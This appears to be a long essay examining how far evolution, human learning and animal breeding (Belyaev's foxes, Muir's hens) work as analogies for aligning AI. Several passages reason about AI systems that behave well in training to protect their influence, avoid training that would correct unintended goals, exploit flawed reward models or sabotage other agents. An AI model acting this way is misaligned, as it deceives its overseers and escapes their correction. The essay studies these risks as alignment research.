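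Human learning does not always turn out well either. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* notes that people adopt children, protect wildlife and buy malaria nets for strangers when they could spend their time on drugs instead. But it concedes that plenty of people take fentanyl until they die. Readers replied that people are also much less kind to weaker creatures than to one another.

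One of those replies estimates how far human learning is from producing someone who would be safe with great power. Choosing the nicest of *n* people takes log₂ *n* bits of selection, so if one person in a thousand is nice enough, about 10 bits are needed. Another reader's most pessimistic estimate was one in a billion, which is still only about 30 bits. By this reasoning, a fairly small improvement to humanlike learning might be enough. But the calculation assumes that someone can tell who is really kind. People who merely act kindly would pass most tests, and nobody has ever been tested with the power to overrule everyone else.

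Many people avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that the drugs would change what they want. This protects their existing values, which is usually good for people. But an AI system with the same foresight could avoid situations in which training would correct an unintended goal.

### Why Byrnes remains pessimistic

Although Byrnes rejects the usual comparison with evolution, he expects future AGI to be dangerous by default. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says that evolution influenced human behaviour in two steps. It produced innate drives, and those drives then shaped what each person learned to want. An AGI's programmers would write the reward function, which plays the role of those drives, so only the second step would remain. Byrnes thinks one step is probably better than two, but says that nobody knows what reward function to write. For example, one that penalizes detected bad behaviour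 also rewards not getting caught.

*The technical alignment problem*, part of Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AGI, explains that both a badly chosen objective and inner misalignment are possible here. Addiction resembles the first failure, and refusing to press Pope's button has the same structure as the second.

Byrnes attributes much of human kindness to innate social drives. Someone who sees a man, Ahmed, queuing for ice cream learns where to get ice cream and how long it takes. Most people also feel a little sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or feel some pressure to do as others are doing. Byrnes argues that an AGI without social drives would learn the facts about Ahmed, including what he wants, but would not care about him. He says psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others end up teaching them to fake empathy. He guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion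 and following norms would amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what they are.

Byrnes also retells human history without natural selection in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). A designer named Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She writes their learning algorithm and innate drives, and the design works well when she tests it in Africa. When she returns today, people take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Their behaviour surprises Ev even though she wrote every drive, because people kept learning and changing their surroundings after she left. Few of them set out to maximize their reward signals, but over generations their technology has come to stimulate the drives more and more directly.

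The story answers the objection that evolution worked on the wrong level, since Ev does the same job as an AI programmer. But it adds no new evidence, because it reinterprets the same human history. Ev also left people alone for 100,000 years, and Byrnes accepts that developers could supervise their systems much more closely. He doubts, though, they could keep up with an AGI that was constantly developing new ideas and options.

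### Where the lifetime comparison fails

Byrnes considers today's language models safer than the brain-like AGI he expects, because pretraining, which has no close equivalent in the brain, makes them imitate people automatically. A model trained on a sentence becomes more likely to write that sentence in the same context. A person who hears a sentence gets better at predicting speech, but speaking requires separate commands to the mouth, and people imitate others only when something motivates them to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired friend does it, or avoid it because a disliked classmate does. Pretrained models need no such motive, so they can pick up decent behaviour without social drives.

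*Foom & Doom 2* uses invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. A network with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on ratings of its answers raises it to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 per cent. Measured in bits, pretraining contributes about 156 and the later stages together about 8. Byrnes warns that models may become less trustworthy as reinforcement learning contributes more. If so, human learning would become a better guide to AI while the protection that imitation provides weakened.

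The amount of data also differs. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, or 50,000 times as many. The training data therefore covers far more kinds of people and situations than any child encounters, but only through text. A model has no body that can be hungry or hurt, and it does not spend years depending on parents, so its training lacks much of what shapes human values.

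A person's reward circuits are also largely fixed by the genome, and nobody can rewrite them when a child develops bad habits. Developers can change an AI's reward, add training examples or restart training. In this respect, human outcomes may make AI look harder to align than it is. Byrnes points to another difference that could make AI harder to align than humans. He thinks human compassion depends on rewards that respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions, whereas the usual rewards in AI training depend only on what the system does.

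It is unclear how much people use reinforcement learning for thinking. Karpathy believes they use it mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because assuming that people learn intellectual tasks this way helps him predict his own and other people's behaviour. If Karpathy is right, human experience with reward is weaker evidence about models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

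## Breeding experiments: selection with a chosen target

Animal breeding uses the same mechanism as natural selection, except that a person decides which animals reproduce. The breeder picks the target, controls the animals' surroundings and can change course when the results are bad. AI developers have the same kinds of control over training, whereas nobody had them over human evolution. Some critics of the evolutionary argument therefore think that the breeding of foxes, hens and dogs is a better guide to AI than human evolution is.

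### Breeding humans for friendliness

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared training to selective breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He imagines a programme that breeds humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to let others correct or stop you). He thinks the people it produced would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at "a level very far beyond current human abilities".

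Christiano's argument depends heavily on the breeding programme never stopping. In the sharp left turn scenario, abilities jump and earlier training fails to carry over, but Christiano's breeders test each generation when it is only slightly cleverer than the one before. He expects AI training to be similar, because no foreseeable method involves training a system at a low level of intelligence and then relying on it at a much higher one.

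Supporters of the comparison add that docility is an easier target than a complicated goal such as inclusive genetic fitness. A breeder can also deliberately separate the target from its proxies, which natural selection cannot do. For example, a breeder who suspects that some dogs obey only when someone is watching can hide, then breed from the dogs that still obey.

Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. Nobody has tried to breed friendlier humans, so the evidence comes from other animals.

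### The Siberian foxes

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into their cage, according to Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. *Human Social Evolution*, a paper on whether humans domesticated themselves, says that about the tamest 10 per cent became parents in each generation. The foxes' behaviour changed greatly within ten generations. Today's tame foxes seek out people and play with them much as puppies do, according to a genetic study of them, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*.

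The breeder's equation, which is Lande's equation for a single trait, shows why breeding can work this fast:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the population's, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If tameness follows a bell curve and only the tamest tenth breed, S is 1.75 standard deviations. If h² is one third, R is 0.58 standard deviations. Ten generations at that rate would raise the average by nearly six standard deviations, provided that the heritable variation does not run out.

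Belyaev was also strengthening a tendency toward friendliness that the fox population already had. Lord and colleagues traced the foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers began breeding foxes in the 1880s. Earlier attempts had failed because most captive foxes would not breed and mothers often ate their young. Experts at the time believed that docile foxes had more offspring, and the island's foxes became unusually friendly. A Canadian promoter sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928.

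Belyaev's attempts with other species fit this explanation. Rats that already lived close to people changed significantly within 13 generations. Wild river otters were not used to people, few bred in captivity, and his group gave up on them. Change can be even faster where a disposition is already common. In a study that started with nervous dogs, their descendants' behaviour changed in three generations.

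In this respect a pretrained language model is more like a farm fox than a wild otter. Fine-tuning can strengthen the kindness and honesty the model has already learned to imitate, but careless training could strengthen lying and flattery just as quickly.

The otters are also a reminder that the famous cases of breeding are mostly successes. People have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, so someone who judges breeding by successes like golden retrievers will overestimate how often it works.

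### Side effects in foxes and dogs

According to popular accounts of the experiment, selection for tameness also produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Many domesticated species supposedly share these traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. If the accounts are right, selecting for one disposition can also change seemingly unrelated traits, and training an AI system to be helpful might do the same.

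Lord and colleagues found little support for this. They compared how common the traits were in Belyaev's tame foxes and in unselected farm foxes.

| Trait | Tame foxes (per cent) | Unselected foxes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12 | 1 |
| Curled tail | 9 | 1 |
| Brown mottling | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23 | 0.17 |

White patches and floppy ears had already appeared on the Canadian farms, where breeders selected for unusual coats. Both Russian populations also descended from few animals, so chance alone could explain even the large differences. If genes for tameness caused white patches, the tamest foxes should be the most likely to have them, but nobody has shown that they are. In rats bred for tameness, white patches and tameness were inherited separately.

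Biologists still disagree about the syndrome. Melinda Zeder's *Straw Foxes* (2020) disputes the critique, while *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that the shared traits exist but gives them a different cause. The dispute is about ears and coats, not whether the foxes became tame. Some bodily changes are probably part of tameness itself. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, reports much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the tame foxes, as one would expect of less fearful animals.

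A clearer case is the breeding of bulldogs and pugs for flat faces, which also gave them breathing problems because a shorter skull leaves less room for the airway. Selection for one trait changed another, as with the arms and legs in the earlier example of Lande's equation. To catch a similar side effect in training, developers would have to measure the affected trait as well as the one they are training for.

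### Hens bred for eggs

A side effect is more troubling when the unwanted trait helps an animal score well. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, a paper on injurious behaviour in hens, describes a commercial strain, Dekalb XL, in which more than 20 years of selection significantly increased egg production. Over the same period, deaths from aggression, feather pecking and cannibalism rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks.

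One explanation is that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, as *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* puts it in a discussion of how to evaluate scientists. Suppose nine hens share a cage and each lays 250 eggs a year if all are peaceful. An aggressive hen lays 10 more eggs by taking more than her share of food, but each of the other eight lays 5 fewer as a result. If one hen is aggressive, she lays 260 and the others lay 245, so a farmer who breeds from the best layers will choose her. Once all nine are aggressive, each gains 10 eggs and loses 40, so each lays only 220.

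In an experiment that began in 1982, the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages instead (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. In the example above, this method would choose the peaceful cage, which laid 2,250 eggs in total, over the aggressive one, which laid 1,980. Annual mortality in Muir's group cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. By then the hens died about as often as unselected hens kept alone, with no cage-mates to attack them, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments.

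The two hen results come from different strains, so they do not directly compare the two methods of selection. Muir's unselected hens lived alone, so comparing the selected hens with them does not rule out that better conditions explain part of the fall in mortality. But the review describes similar results in other species. When researchers selected *Arabidopsis*, a small plant, for leaf area, selecting groups changed the trait and selecting individuals did not. In flour beetles, selecting groups could make populations larger or smaller, while selecting individuals was ineffective.

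Pecking raised the individual egg count that breeders were selecting on, so the aggressive hens resulted from a poor choice of measure, not from inner misalignment. The same fault occurs when raters reward flattery or when an AI model exploits a flaw in its reward. The hens do show that a harmful trait can spread for decades while the measured result improves. Farmers knew about the pecking and often trimmed hens' beaks, which limits the injuries but leaves the disposition to peck. Developers do something similar when they block a model's harmful answers without changing what produces them.

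Competition made the problem worse. *The Selfish Machine* calls natural selection "ruthlessly competitive", and altruism evolves only under particular conditions. Breeders could have avoided that competition, but they brought it back by comparing hens that shared a cage. When a language model answers a question by itself, it can't raise its score by harming another copy. But if several AI agents share a task and each receives its own score, one may gain by hoarding resources or spoiling the others' work. Scoring the whole group together would remove that incentive but make it harder to tell which agent had helped.

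### What developers can reward

Breeders can favour traits that would be useless in the wild. A teacup dog would not survive long among wolves, but breeders produced it because people wanted tiny dogs. Developers have even more freedom than breeders. They also control the reward itself, which parents do not. Bullying, cheating and revenge can feel good, so children may learn from rewards their parents would never have chosen. In principle, developers could consistently reward a model for behaving better than people usually do.

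In practice, developers can reward only what they or their scoring programs can recognize. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function we would want an arbitrarily intelligent AI to pursue as hard as it could. He is most hopeful about methods in which the reward function gets smarter as the system being trained does.

Defenders of the evolutionary argument point out that a tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to people, but selection by wary prey did not remove it because deer have trouble telling orange from green. They argue that training may likewise leave a model with strange traits where its developers cannot see them. Breeders face less of this risk, they say, because they begin with an animal they know well. A dog is still a mammal with familiar needs after many generations of breeding, but nothing comparable limits what a neural network can become.

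Critics reply that the number of possible networks matters less than which ones training tends to find. Networks trained on different data often learn similar internal representations, and gradient descent favours simple solutions. Developers can also specify the behaviour they want with billions of examples, which gives them far more control than a breeder, who could not breed a dog to speak English. This is a good reason to doubt that training gives random results, but it does not show that the simplest solution is the intended one. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people.

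### Breeding something cleverer than the breeder

The foxes in Belyaev's experiment could not work out why a hand had entered their cages. A fox that understood the test might have acted tame in order to be kept for breeding, and Belyaev could not then have judged its disposition from its behaviour. Breeders have never faced this problem, because they have always been much cleverer than their animals. Pessimists about AI therefore think the successes with foxes and dogs are weak evidence about systems that can understand their own tests.

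Christiano accepts much of this. He says that once an AI is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to perform well in training, because performing well protects its influence over the world. Selecting on behaviour would then fail to separate friendly systems from the others. But he thinks developers can study this kind of deception in advance. Supporters of his comparison also expect the overseer to be nearly as capable as the system it oversees, and they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming a huge gap between the two.

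The disagreement thus depends partly on how fast abilities grow. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a trusted predecessor can help test it. After a sudden jump, the overseers would be much less capable than the system, like foxes trying to breed humans. Even gradual progress would not guarantee success, since the hens' breeders were far more intelligent than the hens and still selected for the wrong thing.

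Some supporters of the breeding comparison also doubt that an AI with the intended traits would be safe at every level of ability. Dogs are affectionate, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But a superintelligent AI with a dog's psychology might decide that humans are mediocre owners. It could replace them with ideal owners that play all day and never leave the house, changing or killing the existing humans to do so.

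The same supporters answer that breeders making dogs more intelligent would also have time to select for better goals. To do so, the breeders would need to know how a dog would treat its owner if it no longer depended on that owner for food. They cannot test an ordinary dog in that position, and a much cleverer dog might recognize the test.

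## Human behaviour: whether people pursue genetic fitness

The evolutionary argument depends on the claim that people do not pursue genetic fitness itself. The debate over this claim conflates four questions: whether people consciously aim to spread their genes, whether they behave as if they did, whether the human species has multiplied, and whether it will keep multiplying. A writer who cites condoms and one who cites the world's 8 billion people can both be right, because they are answering different questions.

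### What people aim at

Soares uses two imaginary offers to examine whether people pursue genetic fitness. The first would replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that calculates where to settle and what to eat, without changing your appeal to potential partners. A person who cared only about fitness would accept. In the second, harsher offer, you would die and your atoms would become a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Soares expects people to refuse both offers, and also doubts that parents would see their children as nearly worthless if the children moved from biological bodies to computers.

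Nobody has faced these choices, but men can already have many genetic children without raising them, by donating sperm. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate, the pseudonymous critic TekhneMakre observes that men are rarely very interested in doing so. Jacob Cannell replies that some donors go to great lengths for little or no money, and that a few men have committed serious crimes to father more children. Neither gives figures. Clinics turn some volunteers away, and many countries limit how many families one donor can help, so the number of donors understates the number of willing men. But if most men wanted descendants above all else, they would compete fiercely for the available places.

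Most people want children. In surveys in richer countries, the average ideal number of children is usually between two and three. That desire has a natural stopping point, unlike a desire to maximize fitness. Cannell points out that the nobility cared a great deal about bloodlines, and that "be fruitful and multiply" is an old instruction. TekhneMakre accepts that a few people come close to pursuing fitness, such as the most prolific sperm donors and women who choose to have a dozen children.

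### Whether people act as if they wanted descendants

People could behave much as if they were pursuing genetic fitness without having that aim, since desires for sex, status and children might together produce as many descendants as possible. Birth rates suggest that these desires no longer do so. The world average fell from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today (Geruso and Spears, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, 2026). Two thirds of people live in countries where the average is below two. South Korea's rate was 0.8 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). It reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, and by September births had risen for 27 months in a row (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026).

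A low birth rate does not by itself show that people are failing to spread their genes. A couple with eight children, three of whom survive to become parents, spreads its genes less than a couple with five children, four of whom do. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of this trade-off between the number of children and their chances of becoming parents among Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

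The trade-off seems to have disappeared in rich countries. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) studied 409,629 British people and found that those with more siblings had slightly more children themselves, with a correlation of 0.1. Parents of large families therefore tended to have more grandchildren, both because they had more children and because each child had slightly more children. A British couple who wanted as many grandchildren as possible should generally have had more children than most couples do.

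Wealth provides another test, because people who act as if they wanted descendants should use extra resources to raise more of them, as they once did. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that, in about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, the richest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Lower child mortality probably explains part of the difference. After industrialization, the relationship reversed in much of the world. Economists explain this with two opposing effects: a higher wage makes children more affordable, but parents also give up more income for each hour they spend on childcare. Where the second effect is larger, people are having fewer children so that they can have more of the other things they value, as Soares says they do.

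Behaviour can even change in the opposite direction to the one selection currently favours. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, studied Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Among mothers with a university-level education, having a first child one standard deviation later was associated with fewer children, a difference equal to 14 per cent of the average for all women born in the same year. Among mothers with only primary education, the difference was 30 per cent. Yet university-educated women born in 1977 had their first child at an average age of 27.4, three years older than those born in 1966. Some women who started late probably wanted fewer children anyway, so these figures do not show that delay itself reduced family size.

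Contraception is the best-known example of the mismatch. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes one explanation, called adaptive lag, in which selection never shaped people to choose the best family size, because a desire for sex was enough to produce children. Modern contraception then separated sex from reproduction. Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew herbal methods. If so, people have long been able to avoid some births without their numbers collapsing. But cheap and reliable methods are recent, and fertility fell to today's levels only after people had them.

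Avoiding a birth can also increase fitness if it helps an older child survive. Clearer evidence of mismatch comes from people who could easily raise several more children but choose not to.

### Foragers and farmers

People living more like their ancestors come closer to acting as if they wanted descendants. Hunter-gatherer couples had about five children on average, and more than half died before they could reproduce, according to the study *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency*. Births were far enough apart for parents to carry the youngest child while the others walked. This spacing may have left more surviving children than more frequent births would have.

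*Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* collects estimates of population growth before farming, which range from only 0.001 to 0.003 per cent a year. At 0.002 per cent, a population takes about 35,000 years to double. Hunger and disease helped keep numbers low, so this slow growth does not show that foragers had little interest in reproducing.

When food became easier to produce, people had more children. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites an estimate, based on ancient cemeteries, that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 with the move to farming. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* found that in small-scale societies today, women who did more farming tended to have more children. An increase of one standard deviation in farming's share of their work was associated with 0.33 more children. Women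 who did more foraging tended to have fewer, though that result was less certain.

Infanticide can be compatible with pursuing genetic fitness, because a mother who cannot feed two infants may leave more descendants by raising one than by trying to raise both. It is also hard to know how common infanticide was. Researchers sometimes infer it from a shortage of girls, as among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines with 129 boys for every 100 girls aged 15 or under. Page, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many Agta boys?*, proposed instead that Agta women give birth to more boys because more males die young.

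### How far the species has spread

Cannell argues that people's aims matter much less than the result. Measured by the number of copies of its genome, the human species is more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Cannell thinks Soares criticizes one detail of evolution's design, the lack of an explicit desire for fitness, and overlooks how well the design worked.

Cannell gives no ape counts. The world has about 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations estimates in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). Cannell's claim is true if a typical great ape species has fewer than 830,000 members, one ten-thousandth of the human population. Common estimates for every other great ape species are well below that. Chimpanzees may number about 300,000, which would make humans about 28,000 times as numerous. There are perhaps 20,000 bonobos, which would make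 humans over 400,000 times as numerous.

Some of this gap exists because people have hunted apes and cleared their forests. Most of it is recent. At the end of the last ice age, the world had roughly 5 to 20 million people, or 17 to 67 times today's number of chimpanzees. The rest of the increase came with farming and industry. This helps Cannell's case in one respect, because human numbers grew enormously while people were gaining power over their surroundings.

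TekhneMakre mainly objects that selection favours variants that become *relatively* more common. If every family doubles in size, the population doubles, but no variant gains on any other. A variant can even spread while harming the whole species, as with the trees that replaced bushes. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and between species. TekhneMakre accepts this but says it is far too weak to have contributed much to the evolution of human brains. That seems right, and it makes population size a poor measure of what selection favoured in human ancestors.

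By the relative measure, people with more options are currently doing worse. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui calculated 33 genetic scores, each of which adds up many gene variants to predict a trait. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children. The effects were small, with several average scores shifting by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. Migration or the choice of volunteers may explain part of the shift.

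Cannell also argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations, built by dinosaurs or elephants, that died out this way. But there are no signs that any other species ever built a civilization, so humans are the only known case. Cannell acknowledges that we could not be discussing the question if our own ancestors had done the same.

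### Whether people will keep multiplying

The world's population is still growing, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They write in their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to the replacement rate, at which each generation is as large as the last (about 2.1 children per woman where few children die).

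South Korea's recent increase is weak evidence against this view. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examined 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped below 1.5 again. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) estimates that if global fertility stayed at 1.35, the world's population would fall below 10,000 in about a thousand years. This extrapolation is too speculative to rely on as a forecast.

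Selection should push fertility back up, because people who want more children pass on more of their genes. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) estimates the effect with the breeder's equation, R = h²S, where R is the change in fertility per generation. Suppose that women average 1.5 children and that the number varies between women as it would by chance. The average child then comes from a family of 2.5 children, because large families contribute more children than small ones, so S, the difference between the two averages, is 1. Studies of twins and families put h², the share of the variation that is genetic, at 0.2 to 0.4. If h² is 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation and reaches 2.1 after two generations, or about 60 years. Collins and Page's model gives a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared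 with 11.3 billion without this effect.

Events have not followed the model so far. Geruso and Spears find that where the average number of children women have in their lifetime has fallen to a low level, it has not risen again. The genetic effect may also be smaller than the model predicts. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) cites a heritability (h²) estimate of 0.15, which would halve the rate of increase. Cultural changes can easily outweigh an effect that small.

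Some religious groups still have large families. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel average about six children. In a model by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, described in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), such groups become a larger share of the population until the total population grows again. Demographers quoted in *Perpetually Declining Population?* doubt that this will happen, because "high fertility" used to mean six children per woman and now means 2.5. Some children also leave the group they were born into. If women in a group average three children, half of them daughters, and 60 per cent of the daughters keep the group's way of life, each woman is replaced by only 0.9 women on average. The group then shrinks unless outsiders join it.

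Some of Cannell's critics imagine that people will upload their minds to computers and reproduce digitally, which could lead to a future with trillions of happy people and no human DNA. Cannell replies that many people could not afford uploading or would not want it, and that a predicted failure cannot count as evidence of failure. TekhneMakre answers that people's present wishes are evidence, and that many people would already be glad to leave DNA behind. This is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, although people may not act as they say they would once the technology exists.

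Gene editing is a less convincing example of people disregarding genetic fitness. Parents who would accept edits to protect a child from disease care more about the child than about an exact DNA sequence. But a person typically differs from the standard reference genome at 4 to 5 million places, so even a thousand edits would leave almost all of the parents' variants intact. *Techno-natalism* (2025) suggests that such technologies might even increase births. Assisted reproduction already accounts for 6 to 7 per cent of births in Israel and Denmark.

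### Which measure matters for AI

Each way of measuring human success corresponds to a different question about a trained system.

| Measure | Result for humans | Comparable question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious aims | Very few people aim at fitness | Does the system plan to achieve its training objective? |
| Choices of people with plenty of resources | Most stop far short of the children they could raise | What does the system do when the objective no longer helps it get other things? |
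| Number of people alive | Over 10,000 times that of any other great ape species | How much of the objective have all such systems achieved so far? |
| Future numbers | A decline is likely this century, and its length is disputed | How much will they achieve once they are more powerful? |

The first two measures are enough to support the modest claim that a system trained on X need not want X, and Cannell's population count does not contradict it. The count matters for the further claim that the result would be disastrous, because people who don't aim for genetic fitness have still produced a great deal of what selection favoured.

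Soares accepts that people's love for their children is close to a desire for fitness, but argues that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. Loving one's children is a proxy for spreading one's genes. An AI might likewise value a proxy for human welfare, then find a way to get the proxy without the welfare.

How bad this sounds depends partly on the threshold for success. In *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, an exchange with another critic, Cannell counts any result well above zero as at least a partial success, even a future with only a few million people. The critic guesses that the future will contain about 1 per cent of the maximum value by evolution's standard, and calls that a failure. Cannell replies that nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich because $100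 trillion is possible. For AI, the percentage may matter less than how the loss affects people. They could live very well on Earth while most of the galaxy stayed empty, or they could be a small, powerless remnant in a future with the same total value.

Cannell's case also relies on large numbers of people. Individuals vary widely in how much they want children, but these differences average out, so a population can score well on genetic fitness even if few of its members pursue it. Cannell concedes in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that this protection would be lost if a single AI took over. He compares that case to one medieval person gaining magical power over the world, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness. Having many AI systems would help only if their unintended goals differed, and copies of one model would share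 them.

The population count is also a flawed guide to powerful AI because people needed children as workers, heirs and soldiers for most of history. Pursuing wealth and security therefore produced descendants too. TekhneMakre argues that we can learn little about what people want from this success, and that we should look at what they do when they no longer need children for such purposes. An AI system might likewise serve its users well while it depends on them to keep it running. The birth rates of rich people are therefore a closer parallel to a powerful AI than the growth of farming populations. Those rates are low but not zero, so people keep part of what selection favoured even when it no longer brings them wealth or security.

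By the end of the debate, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution in the ordinary sense and instead called them "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected for one thing and produced agents that pursue another. Humans are not "values-misaligned" with evolution, since evolution has no goals, but an AI system could be misaligned with its developers in both ways.

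## Human behaviour: whether modern life is a test of generalisation

Researchers test whether a trained system generalizes by giving it situations absent from its training and checking whether it still does what they want. Many people who treat sweets and contraception as warnings about AI assume that human history was a test of this kind. They say that natural selection trained humans in the ancestral environment, and that the behaviour it favoured did not carry over when the modern world gave people new options. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2025), paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that a mind's evolution or training "tells you little about what it will want" in other settings.

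Pope thinks this misdescribes the human case, because no living person learned anything in the ancestral environment.

### Two training runs

Each person starts life with a new brain and keeps learning from rewards and mistaken predictions until death. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as different "training runs" of the same learning process. A test of generalisation would need a single learner, such as a forager who grew up hunting gazelle and then moved to a modern city. Comparing a forager with an office worker is not such a test, because they have similar genes but learned from different experiences.

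Two learners with different experiences usually differ more than one learner does in two places. A forager who moved to the city at 40 would keep most of her tastes and loyalties, while a child born there would never acquire many of them. Pope concludes that people who treat human history as a test of generalisation will overestimate how much a trained AI will change after its release.

Defenders of the analogy can answer that the genome has changed little, as have the circuits it builds to reward sweetness and punish injury. Those circuits now respond to foods that did not exist when selection shaped them, so modern life does test them on new inputs. But modern life is a new training run for the values each person learns.

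### Ice cream

Both sides use ice cream as an example. Yudkowsky uses it to extend the argument about the taste for sugar to fat and salt. Few foods in the ancestral environment separated these tastes from nourishment, but ice cream does, and people choose the taste over the nourishment.

A commenter on Pope's essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* sees the same problem here as in the red-door maze. A designer can communicate the intended goal only through training examples, and may not realize which other goals the examples need to rule out.

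Pope accepts most of this history but follows a single learner through it:

1. Selection gave people circuits that produce a reward when they taste sugar, fat or salt.
2. A girl living today tries ice cream, and the circuits produce a reward.
3. The reward makes her more likely to seek out ice cream again.
4. Companies find that people will pay for such foods, so they develop more of them.

The girl came to want something that had rewarded her, so her learning did not go wrong at any step. If she had learned from ice cream to like licking cold things and then licked a frozen metal pole, that would have been a failure to generalize.

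Pope concludes that AI developers should not reward bad actions. An AI would acquire a bad habit the way people acquire a taste for ice cream only if it showed the habit during training and was rewarded for it, so developers would have a chance to notice. This differs from the scenarios that worry alignment researchers most, in which a system behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Pope does not say that avoiding bad rewards is easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

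Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated this difficulty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained language models to score well on a learned reward function, and scored the same answers with a larger reward function that stood in for human judgement. During training, scores on the learned function kept rising, while scores on the larger one rose and then fell. The models had come to produce answers that the learned function scored too highly, much as ice cream gets a strong response from taste circuits that evolved around other foods.

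Other readers of *My objections* thought that Pope's lesson amounted to telling developers to use the right reward function, which is the hard part. One reader added that an AI might never come across the bad action in training and discover it later, as people discovered ice cream. That is possible, but if the AI had stopped learning by then, the mechanism would differ from Pope's, because reward could not make the new action a habit. The AI would take the action only if its existing goals favoured it. The red-door maze, unlike ice cream, is an example of this.

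The two sides also disagree about how predictable ice cream was. Yudkowsky said in a podcast interview that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. But a mixture of 30 per cent honey and 70 per cent animal fat exceeds ice cream in all three. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar, so the mixture is about 25 per cent sugar, and animal fat contains a little more salt than ice cream does. Yudkowsky has since argued that aliens who knew what human taste buds evolved to detect might expect people to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not think of frozen cream.

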